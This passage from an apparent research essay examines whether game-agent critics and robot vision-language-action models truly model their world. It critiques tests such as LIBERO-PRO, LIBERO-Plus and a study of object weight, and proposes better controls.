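The choice of scenes makes the problem worse. The diamond, iron and plant tests all start just before the agent collected the item. The reward arrives on the next step, so a critic gets direct feedback about moments like these. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the diamond test doesn't show whether the critic can judge if a distant diamond is reachable.

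A weaker claim, that the critic has an implicit model of the game, is reasonable if a collection of facts can count as one. The critic has learned that a diamond needs an iron pickaxe, and it applies this in maps it has never seen, since the game generates a new map each time. But most people would expect a world model to combine facts learned separately, and the published tests don't check whether the critic does this.

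The data may already contain the scenes for a better test. Naderi and colleagues left 3,281 states out of the iron test because the agent was carrying enough material to make another stone pickaxe. In those states, losing the pickaxe should matter less when a table is nearby, because the agent needs a table to make a replacement. A critic that accounts for these consequences should show a smaller drop in value with a table in view than without one, while the formula above would show the same drop in both cases.

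A critic could still pass that test by using one more learned cue, and in principle it could have a separate cue for every combination. This becomes less likely the more untrained combinations it gets right. As with the corridor, the tester would ideally keep certain combinations out of training. For example, they could train an agent in a version of Crafter where tables never appear near iron, and then place a table near iron.

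### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and written instructions. Many are much larger than the game agents above and have trained on many tasks, so testing them can help show whether greater size and more varied training solve the problem. Researchers often test them in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, noticed that LIBERO's test tasks were nearly identical to its training tasks, so they changed the test tasks. In one example, they told the robot to put the salad dressing in a basket but replaced the dressing with a tin of soup. The robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of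 letters.

These examples suggest that the robot memorised a movement, but they have the same weakness as tests with an unknown sprite, because it isn't clear what the robot should have done. Its training contained no response to a missing bottle, so it may have detected that the bottle was gone and made the movement anyway.

Moving the object is a fairer test, because the right response is to reach for its new position. Zhou and colleagues report that success rates collapsed here too. Two models, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely once the object moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and a stronger one, π0.5, failed beyond about 0.4. In one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never succeeded. All three had scored above 90% on the standard tasks.

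The models performed better when an object had a different colour, texture or size than they did in the position test. They may have recognised the object despite the change, or they may have reached for its usual place without using its appearance. Zhou and colleagues favour the second explanation because the models failed when the object moved.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object already in the scene. The right response was again clear, but the models tended to carry on with the original task. This test used the group of tasks where the models' actions matched the instructions least, so the result may not be typical of the others.

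Testing with new objects is harder on real robots because someone has to set up every scene. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers instead used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects to the robot's first camera image, and a video model then generated what the robot would see as it moved. They also recreated the edited scenes with real objects, an important check because a video model could make an object behave in ways that a real one wouldn't.

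### Heavy milk and the word "carton"

A study of weight shows the effect of a good control most clearly. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tests whether robot models adjust their movements to heavier objects. People lift heavy things more slowly, so a model that does the same might be predicting how the object will behave.

Xu first tested whether seven models contained any information about weight. A simple classifier used each model's signals for the objects' names to guess which of two objects was heavier. It was right about 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore contained some information about weight, but less than they did about an object's material or price.

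Six of the models then had to lift containers in LIBERO. In one task, the instruction changed from "the milk" to "the full carton of milk", and the simulated weight rose from 32 to 309 grams. Xu compared the ten movement commands after the robot closed its gripper with those from the original task:

$$R = \frac{\text{average difference between the two conditions}}{\text{average difference within each condition}}$$

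An $R$ of about 1 means the change had no more effect than running the same task again. Most models scored close to 1, so they lifted the full container the same way they had lifted the original.

Unlike the others, a small model called SmolVLA lifted the full containers more slowly, as a person would, with an $R$ of 1.38 for upward movement. It was reacting to the longer name, so the slower lift isn't evidence that it predicted their weight. When Xu tried "the carton of milk", without the word "full" and with the original weight, SmolVLA slowed down again, with an $R$ of 1.40. It also slowed down for "the empty carton of milk".

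Two other models lifted an open container faster when coffee or soup was visible inside, which is the opposite of what people do. They evidently detected a difference in the picture, but they showed no sign of expecting the container to be heavier.

The objection about unfamiliar scenes also applies here. LIBERO normally gives every object the same low density, so nothing in its training tasks would teach a model to lift a full carton differently from an empty one. Xu also ran the classifiers on the models before any extra training on LIBERO, but the models that did the lifting had presumably received that training. The study therefore doesn't prove that the same network contained the information and failed to use it. To check, Xu could run the classifiers on the models that did the lifting, and train one group of models on containers whose weight depends on their contents.
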